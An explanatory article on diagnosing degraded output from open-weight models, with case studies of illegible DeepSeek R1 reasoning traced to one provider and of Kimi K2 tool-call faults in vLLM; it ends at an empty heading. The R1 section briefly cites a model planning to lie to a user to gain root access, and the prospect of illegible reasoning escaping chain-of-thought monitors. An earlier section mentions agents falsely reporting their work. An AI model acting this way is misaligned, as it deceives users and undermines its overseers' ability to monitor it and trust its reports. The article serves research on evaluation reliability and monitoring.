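# Detecting degraded outputs in open-weight models, and the checks to run before an experiment

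## How published weights become text, and where the damage enters

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's output probabilities for any input. Users download a checkpoint, which is one published version of the weights with its tokenizer and configuration files.

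A checkpoint needs other software to produce text. That software turns a question into numbers, runs the weights on them and turns the result back into words, and the developer controls little of it once the files are out. According to Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, most laboratories release opaque weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave the rest to outsiders. Copies of the same model therefore differ, sometimes badly. These differences matter to research. For example, a published finding about unreadable reasoning in DeepSeek R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was based on one company's copy.

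### From a conversation to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a few bytes. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and joins the model's output tokens back into text. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

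A chat model does the same thing, as explained in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many published checkpoints. The chat template is code that turns a list of messages into one token sequence. It inserts special tokens, which are reserved markers that show where a turn begins, whose turn it is and where it ends. Two models trained from the same base can use different markers, and the guide warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong ones. Even small mistakes can degrade the output. Without the marker that opens the model's own turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message. If the template and the tokenizer each add a start-of-text token, the model reads two. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, added a start-of-text token even in its raw mode. Removing it raised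 Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.34 percentage points.

The inference engine is the software that runs the weights. vLLM and SGLang are common on servers, and llama.cpp and Ollama on personal computers. Hugging Face's Transformers library often serves as the reference implementation, the trusted way of running a checkpoint that people compare other copies against. Engine programmers usually rewrite the developer's code for each architecture to make it faster, using specialised GPU routines called kernels. Some engines also first convert the checkpoint into their own file format, and this conversion can fail silently. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five engines. Of the 132 that arose during conversion, eight produced a model file that looked complete but was wrong, with no warning.

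An engine must also fix the numerical precision, that is, how many bits to spend on each number. Sixteen bits per weight is a common choice. Quantization stores weights or cached values in fewer bits, often eight or four, which saves memory and money at the price of coarser rounding. (Some rounding noise is present in any setup, and *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, separates that benign noise from settings that substantively change the computation.)

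The model produces each token from the tokens before it. The engine stores each token's intermediate values, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. Several engines also reuse the cache across requests that begin with the same text. An error in the cache can affect later tokens too, because the model keeps using the damaged entry for as long as it remains within the attention window.

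The scores then become a choice. With a score z<sub>i</sub> for each token i, the engine computes the probability

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading candidates and a high one spreads it out. At temperature zero the engine simply takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. A second setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

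Developers recommend values for decoding settings, and departing from them is a common cause of problems. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong decoding settings accounted for a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported for K2 Thinking. Kimi's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding, which researchers often choose because it looks more reproducible, can push some reasoning models into repetition. Inference engines also set their own defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used, and turning it off raised a small distilled DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points. A plausible explanation is that worked solutions have to repeat numbers, which the penalty discourages.

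When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a search engine or a command line over several steps, its output also goes through a parser. The model writes each tool call as text, in a format it learned in training, and the parser must find the call and extract the tool's name and arguments. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists different parsers for different model families. In vLLM's "auto" mode, the model writes freely, so the arguments may be malformed. When the user requires a call, vLLM permits only tokens that fit the tool's schema, which guarantees that software can read the call but not that the call is sensible.

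Large checkpoints need expensive hardware, so many researchers use them over the internet through a provider, a company that runs the model and sells access. A router, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several providers. An endpoint is one model served by one provider with one configuration. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, include the time of measurement in their definition of such a service, because its behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Endpoints for the same model can perform very differently. Willison reproduces a test in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored from 36.7% to 93.3% on the same mathematics competition, depending on the provider. The lowest-scoring provider specialises in compressed models. Another, which scored 80%, was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning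 effort.

### Degraded output, corruption and hallucination

Output is degraded when it is worse than, or different in kind from, what the checkpoint produces when run as its developer specifies. Because this definition depends on a comparison, a single strange answer is not enough to apply it with confidence. If the checkpoint itself is faulty, there is no working copy to compare with, and the term then covers visibly broken output.

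Output corruption is damage to the form of the text, such as stray characters, gibberish, loops, broken tool calls, and answers that are empty or stop halfway. A reader can usually spot it without knowing the subject, and a program can search for much of it. Among the 102 engine bugs in which Liu and colleagues found bad output text, 36% showed garbled characters, 20% incoherent text, 15% abnormal length and 13% repetition. The remaining 17% showed outputs that differed between setups with all randomness switched off, which can only be detected by comparing the outputs.

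Hallucination is fluent output that states something false or unsupported. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucination, includes text that is unfaithful to the material the model was given. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, extends the term to any output that is not fully grounded or verifiable. An agent's false report of its own work also counts, such as a statement that it ran a test when it did not. Detecting a hallucination requires outside evidence, such as a source, a calculation or a log of what the agent did.

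Corruption and hallucination call for different detectors, but they can share a cause. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Gemma 3 model in vLLM. When asked to total a sandwich order, the reference implementation calculated $29. The faulty engine calculated $100 in equally tidy sentences, so the form of its answer didn't reveal the error. The engine was mishandling attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, and developers misdiagnosed the fault for months. Healthy models also hallucinate, so false statements count as degraded output only if the properly run checkpoint would have made fewer of them.

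### Three places where faults arise

A fault can occur in the checkpoint, the serving or the harness. Checkpoint faults are errors in the published files, such as bad weights, a mistaken template or a wrong configuration entry. Serving covers everything a host does with those files, including converting and quantizing them and running the engine, cache, parser and router. The harness is the researcher's own code, which prompts the model, runs its tools, reads its answers and scores them, sometimes with a second language model as judge.

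Harness faults are easy to underrate because they leave the model untouched. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with identical prompts and weights, changing only the maximum answer length. The score rose from 0.08% at eight tokens to 93.18% at 1,024. Verma then scored one fixed set of answers under three rules for extracting the final number, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Wrappers around the model can do similar harm. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found that sending prompts through LangChain, a popular library for building applications, changed a small Llama model's scores by about five points on average, although the weights and inference engine were the same. They attribute the change to prompt handling.

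Some components fall on both sides of the boundary. The chat template ships with the checkpoint and the engine applies it, but the harness may also control its use. The *Chat templates* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used test program, documents a separate switch for it. Sampling settings can also depend on the checkpoint, the engine and the harness. This is one reason it is hard to tell where a symptom originated from the symptom alone, as some possible causes of common symptoms show.

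| Symptom | In the checkpoint | In the serving | In the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled characters | Damaged weights or tokenizer file | Faulty kernel, cache or detokenizer | Text read in the wrong encoding |
| Endless repetition | A tendency left by training | Cache error, harsh quantization | Greedy decoding against the developer's advice |
| Broken tool calls | Mistake in the template | Parser for another model family | Earlier calls passed back in the wrong form |
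| Empty or cut-off answers | Wrong end-of-turn token | Output limit below the advertised one | Token limit too small for the reasoning |
| Fluent wrong answers | Limits of the model | Error in the attention code | Extraction rule that picks the wrong number |

Even within the serving software, symptoms do little to identify the cause of a fault. Gu and colleagues classified 70 resolved silent errors (faults that lowered quality without an error message) in vLLM and SGLang. The largest group, 43.8%, showed up only as lower accuracy. The causes were spread fairly evenly: 30.6% were in the engine's general machinery, 25.5% in its implementation of the model, 24.5% in kernels and 19.4% in numerical precision. These figures come from the bug trackers of two engines, so they don't show how often the checkpoint or the harness is at fault.

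An engine that works for one checkpoint may not work for the next. Masoudian and colleagues found that, under greedy decoding, vLLM was nearly indistinguishable from the reference for a small Llama and a small Gemma model but differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures for a small Qwen model.

### Rare faults in long runs

If a fault damages each token independently with probability q, a run of n tokens contains at least one damaged token with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. When q is one in 10,000, that probability is about 5% for an answer of 500 tokens, 39% for 5,000 tokens, and over 99% for 50,000.

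A tester who tries a few dozen short questions may well see no damage. It takes about 30,000 tokens, or 60 answers of 500 tokens, to have a 95% chance of producing at least one damaged token, and the tester still has to notice it. Benchmark scores will barely change either. If damage touches 5% of answers and spoils one in ten of those, the score falls by half a percentage point, which is about one question on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average gpt-oss scores on that test ranging from 74% to 80%, a variation that Epoch AI could not distinguish from chance.

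Real faults are seldom spread so evenly. Some appear only when a server is busy, and these affect fewer runs than the formula predicts but damage them more. Others begin only beyond a certain length, so repeating a short test will never find them. For this reason, the Kimi developers use a mathematics competition with a limit of 98,304 tokens per answer as a stress test. They report that it catches cache and quantization faults that short benchmarks miss. Long outputs are hard to avoid with reasoning models anyway. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test.

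Faults can do more harm in agent runs because the model's output becomes part of its later input. After each step, the harness sends the conversation back to the model, and the text passes through the template and the tokenizer again. At one fault in 10,000 tokens, the first damaged token in a 50,000-token run appears on average around token 10,000, so the model writes the remaining 40,000 or so with the damage in its context. A stray character may have no effect. A malformed tool call is worse because it can lose a result that the next step needs, and the model may copy the bad format from its own history. The 99% therefore counts runs that contain a fault, and how many of those runs are ruined depends on the fault and on how well the model recovers.

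### Attributing a behaviour to the model

The general problem is that a study attributes to the model a behaviour that comes from the setup. Michaelov and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the credit assignment problem, in closed commercial systems, where hidden prompts and filters surround the model. They regard open weights as the remedy because a researcher can run the model alone. That holds if the researcher actually runs it alone and does so correctly. They are also not very worried about hosted copies, which they think settle the question of which version one is using. The measurements by Li and colleagues and Epoch AI make that hard to accept. A hosted endpoint puts an unknown engine, unknown settings and sometimes an unknown precision back between the researcher and the weights.

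If a paper doesn't name its inference engine, readers can seldom find out which one was used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 recent conference papers whose authors ran open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, only 36% named the engine.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that comparing models as agents requires fixing, matching or measuring the inference settings, prompts, memory, tools, evaluator and environment. Even then, the result holds only for that setup. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of blaming the provider for every bad transcript. Some models loop and invent things even when the setup is working correctly, so discarding all such transcripts would remove real findings along with false ones.

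## DeepSeek R1's unreadable reasoning: a published finding traced to one provider

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers want to monitor this text, because on a hard enough task a model may be unable to plan something harmful without writing the plan down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model writing that it will lie to a user to get root access to their computer. A monitor can flag that sentence only if the sentence is readable. If the training that makes models good at reasoning also makes their reasoning unreadable, monitoring will get weaker as models get more capable.

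### The 2025 paper

Arun Jose reported signs of this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). He tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. He classed the other four as non-reasoning models: DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its output).

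For R1, Jose took the first 100 questions, removed the answer choices to make the questions harder, and drew three samples per question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text. He gives excerpts from one chemistry question as examples. R1 restates the problem in ordinary English in the excerpt scored 1. The name Sibelius appears in the middle of a chemical term in the one scored 5. In the one scored 8, R1 writes that "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot", and then gives its answer.

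Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, but always followed it with a legible answer. DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, almost never wrote illegibly, and model size made little difference. Jose therefore thought the likely cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer however it gets there. He also found that the reasoning usually started out legible and then deteriorated, and that harder questions produced more illegible reasoning.

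He considered three explanations for the strange text. It might be a meaningless by-product of unstable training, a compressed or alien form of reasoning that works better than English, or "vestigial", by which he meant that it carries no reasoning but still prompts the model to take its next step. Monitors could ignore meaningless text if they could tell it apart from the rest. The other two explanations are worse for monitoring, because the model would be relying on text that nobody can interpret.

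Jose ran two experiments on QwQ to narrow this down. In the first, he cut each chain of thought at the point where its illegibility score reached 6, gave QwQ only the part before the cut, and made it answer immediately. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. In the second, he drew 100 samples per question and compared legibility with correctness. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. He concluded that the model makes some use of the illegible text, but that such text works no better than plain English.

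### The rerun on another provider

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) recounts doubting the R1 result because R1's reasoning had nearly always been fluent in long use through the router OpenRouter, even on hard questions. To nostalgebraist, the paper's examples looked more like the output of a badly configured server. Such servers produced "token soup", nostalgebraist's term for a jumble of unrelated words and fragments that can appear in the final answer as well as in the reasoning.

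Jose at first replied that he remembered the opposite pattern, in which legible reasoning from R1 was the artefact. He said some providers had returned legible text, but OpenRouter marked them as serving a quantized copy, and when he filtered them out, the text was consistently illegible. The configuration file saved with his code doesn't fit this memory well. It lists two providers for R1, Nebius and an endpoint labelled "targon/fp8", which indicates an 8-bit copy served by the company Targon. The logs show that Targon answered every request.

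The paper kept coming up in later arguments about readable reasoning, so nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's published code. By then, Targon and Nebius no longer offered R1 through OpenRouter, leaving only Novita and Azure. In a first run, the router chose between the two, and many of Azure's responses had an empty final answer, probably because the model ran out of tokens while it was still reasoning. The same thing had happened on Targon, but much less often. For the main run, nostalgebraist used only Novita, which had been fairly reliable in earlier work.

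The 100 questions, the number of samples, the prompts and the judge stayed the same.

| | R1 on Novita (rerun) | R1 on Targon (Jose's saved data) | R1 as reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 2.28 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.76 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| Scored 3 or more | 33% | 79.3% | 70% |
| Scored 5 or more | 0.5% | 34.9% | 45% |
| Scored 7 or more | 0% | 20.3% | 29.4% |
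| Correct | 40.5% | 36.6% | |
| Partially correct | 30.8% | 23.1% | |
| Incorrect | 28.8% | 40.3% | |

The difference in legibility is too large to be due to chance. The two means are about nine standard errors apart, even when the three samples for each question are counted as a single observation. No response on Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist skimmed the transcripts and found none that was meaningfully illegible. A second Novita run, with one sample for every question in GPQA Diamond, gave broadly similar results.

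The last column of the table has a problem of its own. The paper's mean and standard deviation match the saved Targon run almost exactly, but its three threshold percentages match none of the runs that Jose published with his code. A mix-up between "at least" and "more than" wouldn't account for this. It would push all three figures in the same direction, whereas the paper's figure is lower than the saved data at 3 and higher at 5 and 7. The cause is unknown. It makes no difference to the comparison, since Novita's percentages are far below either set. (The rerun has a small slip too: three responses scored exactly 5, which would be 1% of 300, and its table gives 0.5%.)

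### Using accuracy to tell which endpoint is damaged

The legibility scores show that the two endpoints behaved differently, but not which of them differed from the real R1. Someone who held Jose's earlier view could say that Novita was serving a degraded copy that had lost R1's naturally strange reasoning. The precision labels don't help, because both endpoints appear to have used the same 8-bit format. Such labels are weak evidence anyway, because they come from a router's listing and leave out most of the settings that can go wrong.

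Accuracy can help tell which provider's copy was damaged, because damage usually lowers it. A serving fault could make a model's prose stranger or plainer, but it is very unlikely to make the model better at hard science questions. R1 answered incorrectly 28.8% of the time on Novita and 40.3% on Targon. If Novita's copy were the damaged one, either the damage improved its accuracy or, as nostalgebraist points out, Novita was secretly running a different and better model.

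The gap in incorrect answers is 11.5 percentage points, or about three standard errors if the answers were independent. This is only a rough guide because each question was answered three times. Most of the gap consists of answers that moved from incorrect to partially correct. The share of fully correct answers rose by only 3.9 points, which is about one standard error and could be luck. A researcher who gave no partial credit might well have seen no clear difference between a sound endpoint and one that produced gibberish.

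Of the 60 Targon responses that scored 7 or more for illegibility, 42 were incorrect. On the questions where Targon's three samples averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were incorrect, against 48% of Novita's. Some of that 30-point gap probably comes from choosing the questions where Targon's samples had turned out worst, since a second Targon run would probably have done somewhat better on them too. The overall gap of 11.5 points doesn't have this selection bias, because it uses all 100 questions.

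The method works only if both endpoints get the same questions, prompts and settings, and enough tokens to finish their answers. Azure would have scored badly on this test even with good weights, because so many of its answers were blank. Some of Targon's incorrect answers may also be due to incomplete output, since a few of its responses were cut off. Accuracy also only ranks two copies against each other. Novita's R1 is probably closer to the original than Targon's, but it could have faults that these 100 questions don't reveal.

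A serving fault could also explain several of Jose's other observations. He compared R1 with DeepSeek V3 to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the two models necessarily ran on different endpoints, so the comparison could also have picked up a fault that affected only one of them. He also found that R1's reasoning became less readable over the course of a chain of thought, and that harder questions, which take longer reasoning, produced more gibberish. Both patterns fit a rare fault whose damage stays in the context.

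A fault in the serving software makes it harder to explain why R1's final answers were legible even after pages of gibberish, since there is no obvious reason for such a fault to stop when the reasoning ends. The answers may have stayed legible because they are short and follow a familiar form. Still, their legibility is the best remaining argument that something about R1 itself contributed to the gibberish.

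### Jose's reply

Jose replied under the rerun that he found the evidence "pretty convincing" that bad inference setups had contaminated his results. He accepted that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims and conclusions. He wrote that he should have run capability tests on several providers to find out which one was serving R1 properly, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

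He also explained that this was his first time writing up results as a paper rather than a blog post, and he had felt that the claims ought to be substantial and clean. His claims had felt defensible because it was uncertain which providers had the right setup, but he now thought that "defensible to reviewers" had been far too low a standard. He said a more calibrated version would have been a mildly interesting blog post about some of the results. He apologised for not having written that, and said he wasn't sure what to do with the paper.

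He still thought some of the results were interesting despite the provider problem, especially those suggesting that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He also thought the Qwen results were less sensitive to the choice of provider, though he wasn't confident of that. And he thought other evidence still supported the broader claim that reinforcement learning can pull models away from readable English.

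In the rerun, nostalgebraist took the accuracy figures as evidence that the gibberish on Targon was not helping R1 reach the right answer. Jose thought this evidence was weak, because illegible reasoning might help a model compared with no reasoning at all and still be worse than the legible reasoning it could have written. That would be a worry for monitoring, because the model would be getting more out of the text than a monitor could. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun supports only the narrower claim that R1 did worse with gibberish than it would have done with readable text. The stronger claim that the gibberish was of no use was an untested hunch.

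### How much of the paper survives

The results that Jose wants to keep rest mainly on QwQ, which the rerun didn't cover, so there is no direct evidence against them. But the truncation experiment has a weakness regardless of provider, because it removes everything after the first bad passage, including any good reasoning that comes later.

A commenter on Jose's post about the paper illustrated this with an example in which a model adds four numbers correctly but scatters the word "marinade" among the steps. Cutting the text at the first "marinade" removes most of the arithmetic, so accuracy falls even though the stray word had no effect. Jose repeated the experiment with passages of 500 characters instead of about 5,000 and got similar results. The shorter passages make the cut more precise, but it still removes the later reasoning.

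The commenter proposed a better test, which would delete only the nonsensical content and then fine-tune the model on the cleaned text. The fine-tuning would get the model used to the change, since a model may do worse on any text it wouldn't have written itself. The commenter was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than three percent. Jose expected a larger fall where the reasoning is very illegible, because in his experience even capable models can't reliably tell the useful words from the useless ones. He had wanted to run an experiment like this but never did.

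The near-zero correlation in QwQ's 100 samples is harder to interpret. If a serving fault had been filling QwQ's reasoning with gibberish, the illegible samples should have been wrong noticeably more often than the legible ones, as they were for R1 on Targon. They weren't, which modestly supports Jose's belief that the QwQ results are sounder. The result is also consistent with the judge marking QwQ down for reasoning that was merely messy.

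*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a separate attempt to build on the paper, ran into both problems. It examined whether illegible reasoning contributes to open models' answers, and had trouble reproducing Jose's R1 scores at all. In a comment under Jose's post, its author described giving QwQ a complete chain of thought, having it answer several times, and comparing its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. More illegible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared when the researcher controlled for length. Longer reasoning seems to have been both more useful and more likely to get a bad legibility score.

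### Faults of the judge

The paper's main measurement was GPT-4o's illegibility scores. Jose said in his reply that other readers had told him GPT-4o scored some reasoning as too illegible when it was legible but hard to follow. He thought this was a smaller problem than the provider.

The Novita run shows the inflation fairly clearly. A third of its responses scored 3 or more, although nostalgebraist saw nothing illegible in them. The judge criticized the three responses that scored 5 for repetition, convoluted chemical naming, and a molecular notation that might confuse readers who don't know it, but a chemist could presumably have read all three.

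*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports that the scores were not very consistent from one judge model to another, and that they might be flagging Chinese words as illegible even where these made sense in context. It still describes such scores as useful for a first filter, but perhaps not precise enough to show whether a model depends on its illegible text.

None of this explains the difference between the two endpoints in the rerun. The same judge graded both with the same prompt, so a general tendency to score harshly would have raised both averages. The inflation does undermine any claim about absolute levels, such as the share of R1's reasoning that is illegible.

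A different judge can rate the same model very differently. Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether the person who asked the question could follow them. R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum, and no chain of thought from any of their five models scored below 2. They noticed that R1 occasionally switched into Chinese, which their scale deliberately penalises. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, R1 scored 97.8%.

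Their figure and Jose's aren't directly comparable. They used several benchmarks and rated only the responses that reached a correct answer, on the ground that hard questions can confuse a model and make its reasoning poor. That filter would have removed much of Targon's gibberish, most of which ended in wrong answers, but not necessarily all of it, since 18 of the 60 worst Targon responses were at least partially correct. If R1 normally wrote like that, a few such texts would probably have turned up among the correct answers they rated. Their result therefore fits the rerun better than it fits the paper.

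They also checked their judge before using it, which is worth copying. They deliberately damaged good chains of thought by encoding them, swapping in nonsensical words or changing language every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%, depending on the damage. This kind of check shows that a judge gives low scores to real gibberish. Catching the fault in Jose's judge would also require testing it on text that is dense and technical but readable.

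### No reference copy to compare with

DeepSeek has withdrawn R1 from its API, as nostalgebraist notes, so researchers can no longer settle the matter by running the same questions on the official service. Targon's copy is also gone from OpenRouter, so nobody can go back and look for the fault. The conclusion that Targon's copy was damaged rests on one comparison between two commercial endpoints. It is a good inference, and Jose accepts it, but no one has identified a cause.

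Temperature is one possible cause. DeepSeek recommends a setting between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output, and Jose had noticed that a low temperature reduced the illegible text. A stray token that is 1,000 times less likely than the leading one at a temperature of 1 is 100,000 times less likely at 0.6. Over thousands of tokens, that difference can determine whether any stray tokens appear. Both runs used the same configuration apart from the provider, so a difference in temperature would mean that one endpoint had ignored the requested value or applied its own default. A faulty kernel or a damaged cache would explain the gibberish equally well.

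R1's weights are still available, so a group with enough hardware could run them in a reference implementation, at the recommended temperature and on the same 100 questions, to measure how legible the model's own reasoning is. The existing comparison is between two unknown setups. The new test would not show what went wrong at Targon.

The general question of whether training causes unreadable reasoning would also remain open, because a faulty endpoint is not the only possible source of such text. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), researchers used mathematics problems to train small models distilled from R1. Several of their training setups, especially those with high temperatures, produced accurate answers alongside reasoning that contained nonsensical tokens. The researchers had trained these models themselves, so a commercial provider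 is an unlikely cause. The rerun neither confirms nor refutes Jose's figures for R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3 235B, the other open models in which he reported illegible reasoning.

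## Kimi K2's failed tool calls: a fault in the prompt format

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer debugged Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Unlike the researchers who studied R1, the engineer could compare results with the developer's own API, which was still running. The engineer sent the same test requests to that API and to a copy of the model on vLLM. The API made 1,286 valid tool calls, and the copy made 218.

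Most of the gap came from a few missing tokens at the end of the prompt, but someone who had seen only the lower figure could reasonably have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools.

### How software reads and checks a tool call

With each request, the harness sends the conversation and a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments, their types and which are required. For example, the schema for the weather tool in vLLM's documentation requires a location, which is free text, and a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The chat template writes the tool definitions into the prompt, along with any earlier calls and their results.

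To call a tool, Kimi K2 writes a special token that opens a tool-call section, then an identifier such as "functions.get_weather:0", then the arguments in JSON. The API returns the parsed reply along with a finish reason, which is "tool_calls" if the reply contained a call and "stop" if the model ended its turn without one.

The parser may fail to recognise a tool call. A call that parses may still break the schema, for example by giving the unit as "kelvin", and one that satisfies the schema may still name the wrong city. These failures need separate counts because a model can be good at one stage and bad at the next. For example, in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, 33% to 49% of parsed calls from Llama models broke the schema, compared with 3% to 7% for the Ministral 3 models.

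### Three faults between the template and the engine

On vLLM 0.11.0, 3,705 of the roughly 4,000 test requests ended with "stop", compared with 2,679 on Moonshot AI's API. The model rarely attempted a tool call and continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply.

vLLM's usual chat endpoint accepts a list of messages and applies the template itself, while a lower-level endpoint sends finished text to the model unchanged. To find out why the tool calls were failing, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM with the checkpoint's own tokenizer and sent it to the lower-level endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared.

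The weights, kernels and cache were the same in both cases, so they could not be the main cause. The lower-level endpoint also skips the tool-call parser, which means that the test changed two things at once. But the parser only reads what the model has written, and the model had been writing the wrong kind of text. That left vLLM's handling of the template. (Anyone repeating this test should also check the token IDs for a duplicated start-of-text token.)

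A correct Kimi K2 prompt ends with a special token that opens a turn, the word "assistant", and another special token that separates the role from the message. The prompt that vLLM built stopped after the user's message. The tokenizer adds the ending when it receives the argument `add_generation_prompt`. As a security measure, vLLM passes only the arguments that a tokenizer's function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra arguments, so vLLM dropped it without raising an error. Moonshot AI fixed the problem by declaring the argument in the checkpoint's configuration, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard template arguments through.

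The next fault affected only conversations that already contained a tool call. When a model calls a tool without saying anything else, the text of its message is empty. vLLM converted this empty text into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt as literal characters:

`[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`

This fragment appeared just after the start of the assistant's message, where nothing should have come before the tool-call section. From then on, the model's history showed it writing this string before each such call. Moonshot AI changed the template to accept both forms.

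The last fault was in vLLM's parser, which got the tool's name by splitting the call's identifier at the full stop and taking the second part. Kimi K2 sometimes produced the identifier "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". Without a full stop, there was no second part to take, so the parser raised an error and discarded the whole call, even if its arguments were valid.

Moonshot AI's engineers explained that the model tends to copy the style of identifiers already in the conversation. If another system produced the earlier calls, their identifiers may have a different form. Moonshot AI's API avoids this by renaming all the old identifiers before the model reads them, and the company recommends that other hosts do the same. Repairing the prompt also made the bad identifiers much less common.

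These faults are hard to attribute to the checkpoint or the serving software alone. vLLM's filter was deliberate, and Kimi's template presumably worked in the software its developers used, but the two failed in combination. Moonshot AI made its repairs in the checkpoint's files, so two copies of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 downloaded on different days can have the same weights but behave very differently. The engineer recommends templates updated after commit 94a4053 for that model, and after commit 0102674 for the original Kimi K2. If a paper gives only the model's name, readers can't tell which template was used.

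### Scoring the repaired copy

The test requests came from the K2 Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot AI built to check other companies' copies of Kimi K2. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for an adapted version, the test sends recorded conversations to an endpoint and compares the endpoint's next response with the official API's. It doesn't run the tools or continue the conversation. In the documentation's sample conversation, a search tool and a web page reader were available, but the official API responded with ordinary text. A faithful copy should usually respond without calling either tool too.

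The main score, trigger F1, measures how well the endpoint agrees with the official API about when to call a tool. Precision is the share of the endpoint's calls that came where the official API also made one. Recall is the share of the official API's calls that the endpoint matched. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the official API calls a tool in four out of ten conversations. The endpoint calls a tool in five of the ten, including three of the official API's four. Its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%, which gives an F1 of about 67%. Schema accuracy is a separate score, the share of the endpoint's calls that parse and fit the schema. If one of its five calls leaves out a required argument, its schema accuracy is 80%.

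Neither score measures whether a call is sensible. An endpoint that searched for the wrong thing every time could score perfectly on both, as long as it searched at the right moments and in the right format.

| Run | Calls attempted | Invalid calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's API | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 | 100% |
| Moonshot AI's Turbo API | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 | 100% |
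| vLLM, first run | 248 | 30 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM, after the repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 | 76% |

After the repairs, trigger F1 on vLLM was 83.57%, with a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%. The engineer doesn't give an F1 for the first run, but it can't have been higher than about 32%, because that run's 248 calls could match at most 248 of the official API's 1,286. An endpoint that called a tool every time would have had an F1 of about 49%.

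Schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76% even though the copy had become far better. The broken copy attempted few calls, and most of those were valid, so a researcher who looked only at schema accuracy would have preferred the broken copy. The post also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, which means only that 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed.

The post's table and text differ slightly on the final result. The table gives 1,007 valid calls and 318 errors, while the text gives 971 and 316. These add up to 1,325 and 1,287 attempts, so the figures may come from different runs. By either count, valid calls rose more than fourfold.

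An F1 of 83.57% is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect copy would score. Kimi K2's replies are randomly sampled, so even the official API's answers would not always match its earlier ones. EvalScope's rough pass mark for K2 Thinking, a later reasoning model, is 73%, which suggests that considerable disagreement is normal. Scoring the official API against its own recorded answers would give a better baseline for each model.

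### Calls to tools that were not on offer

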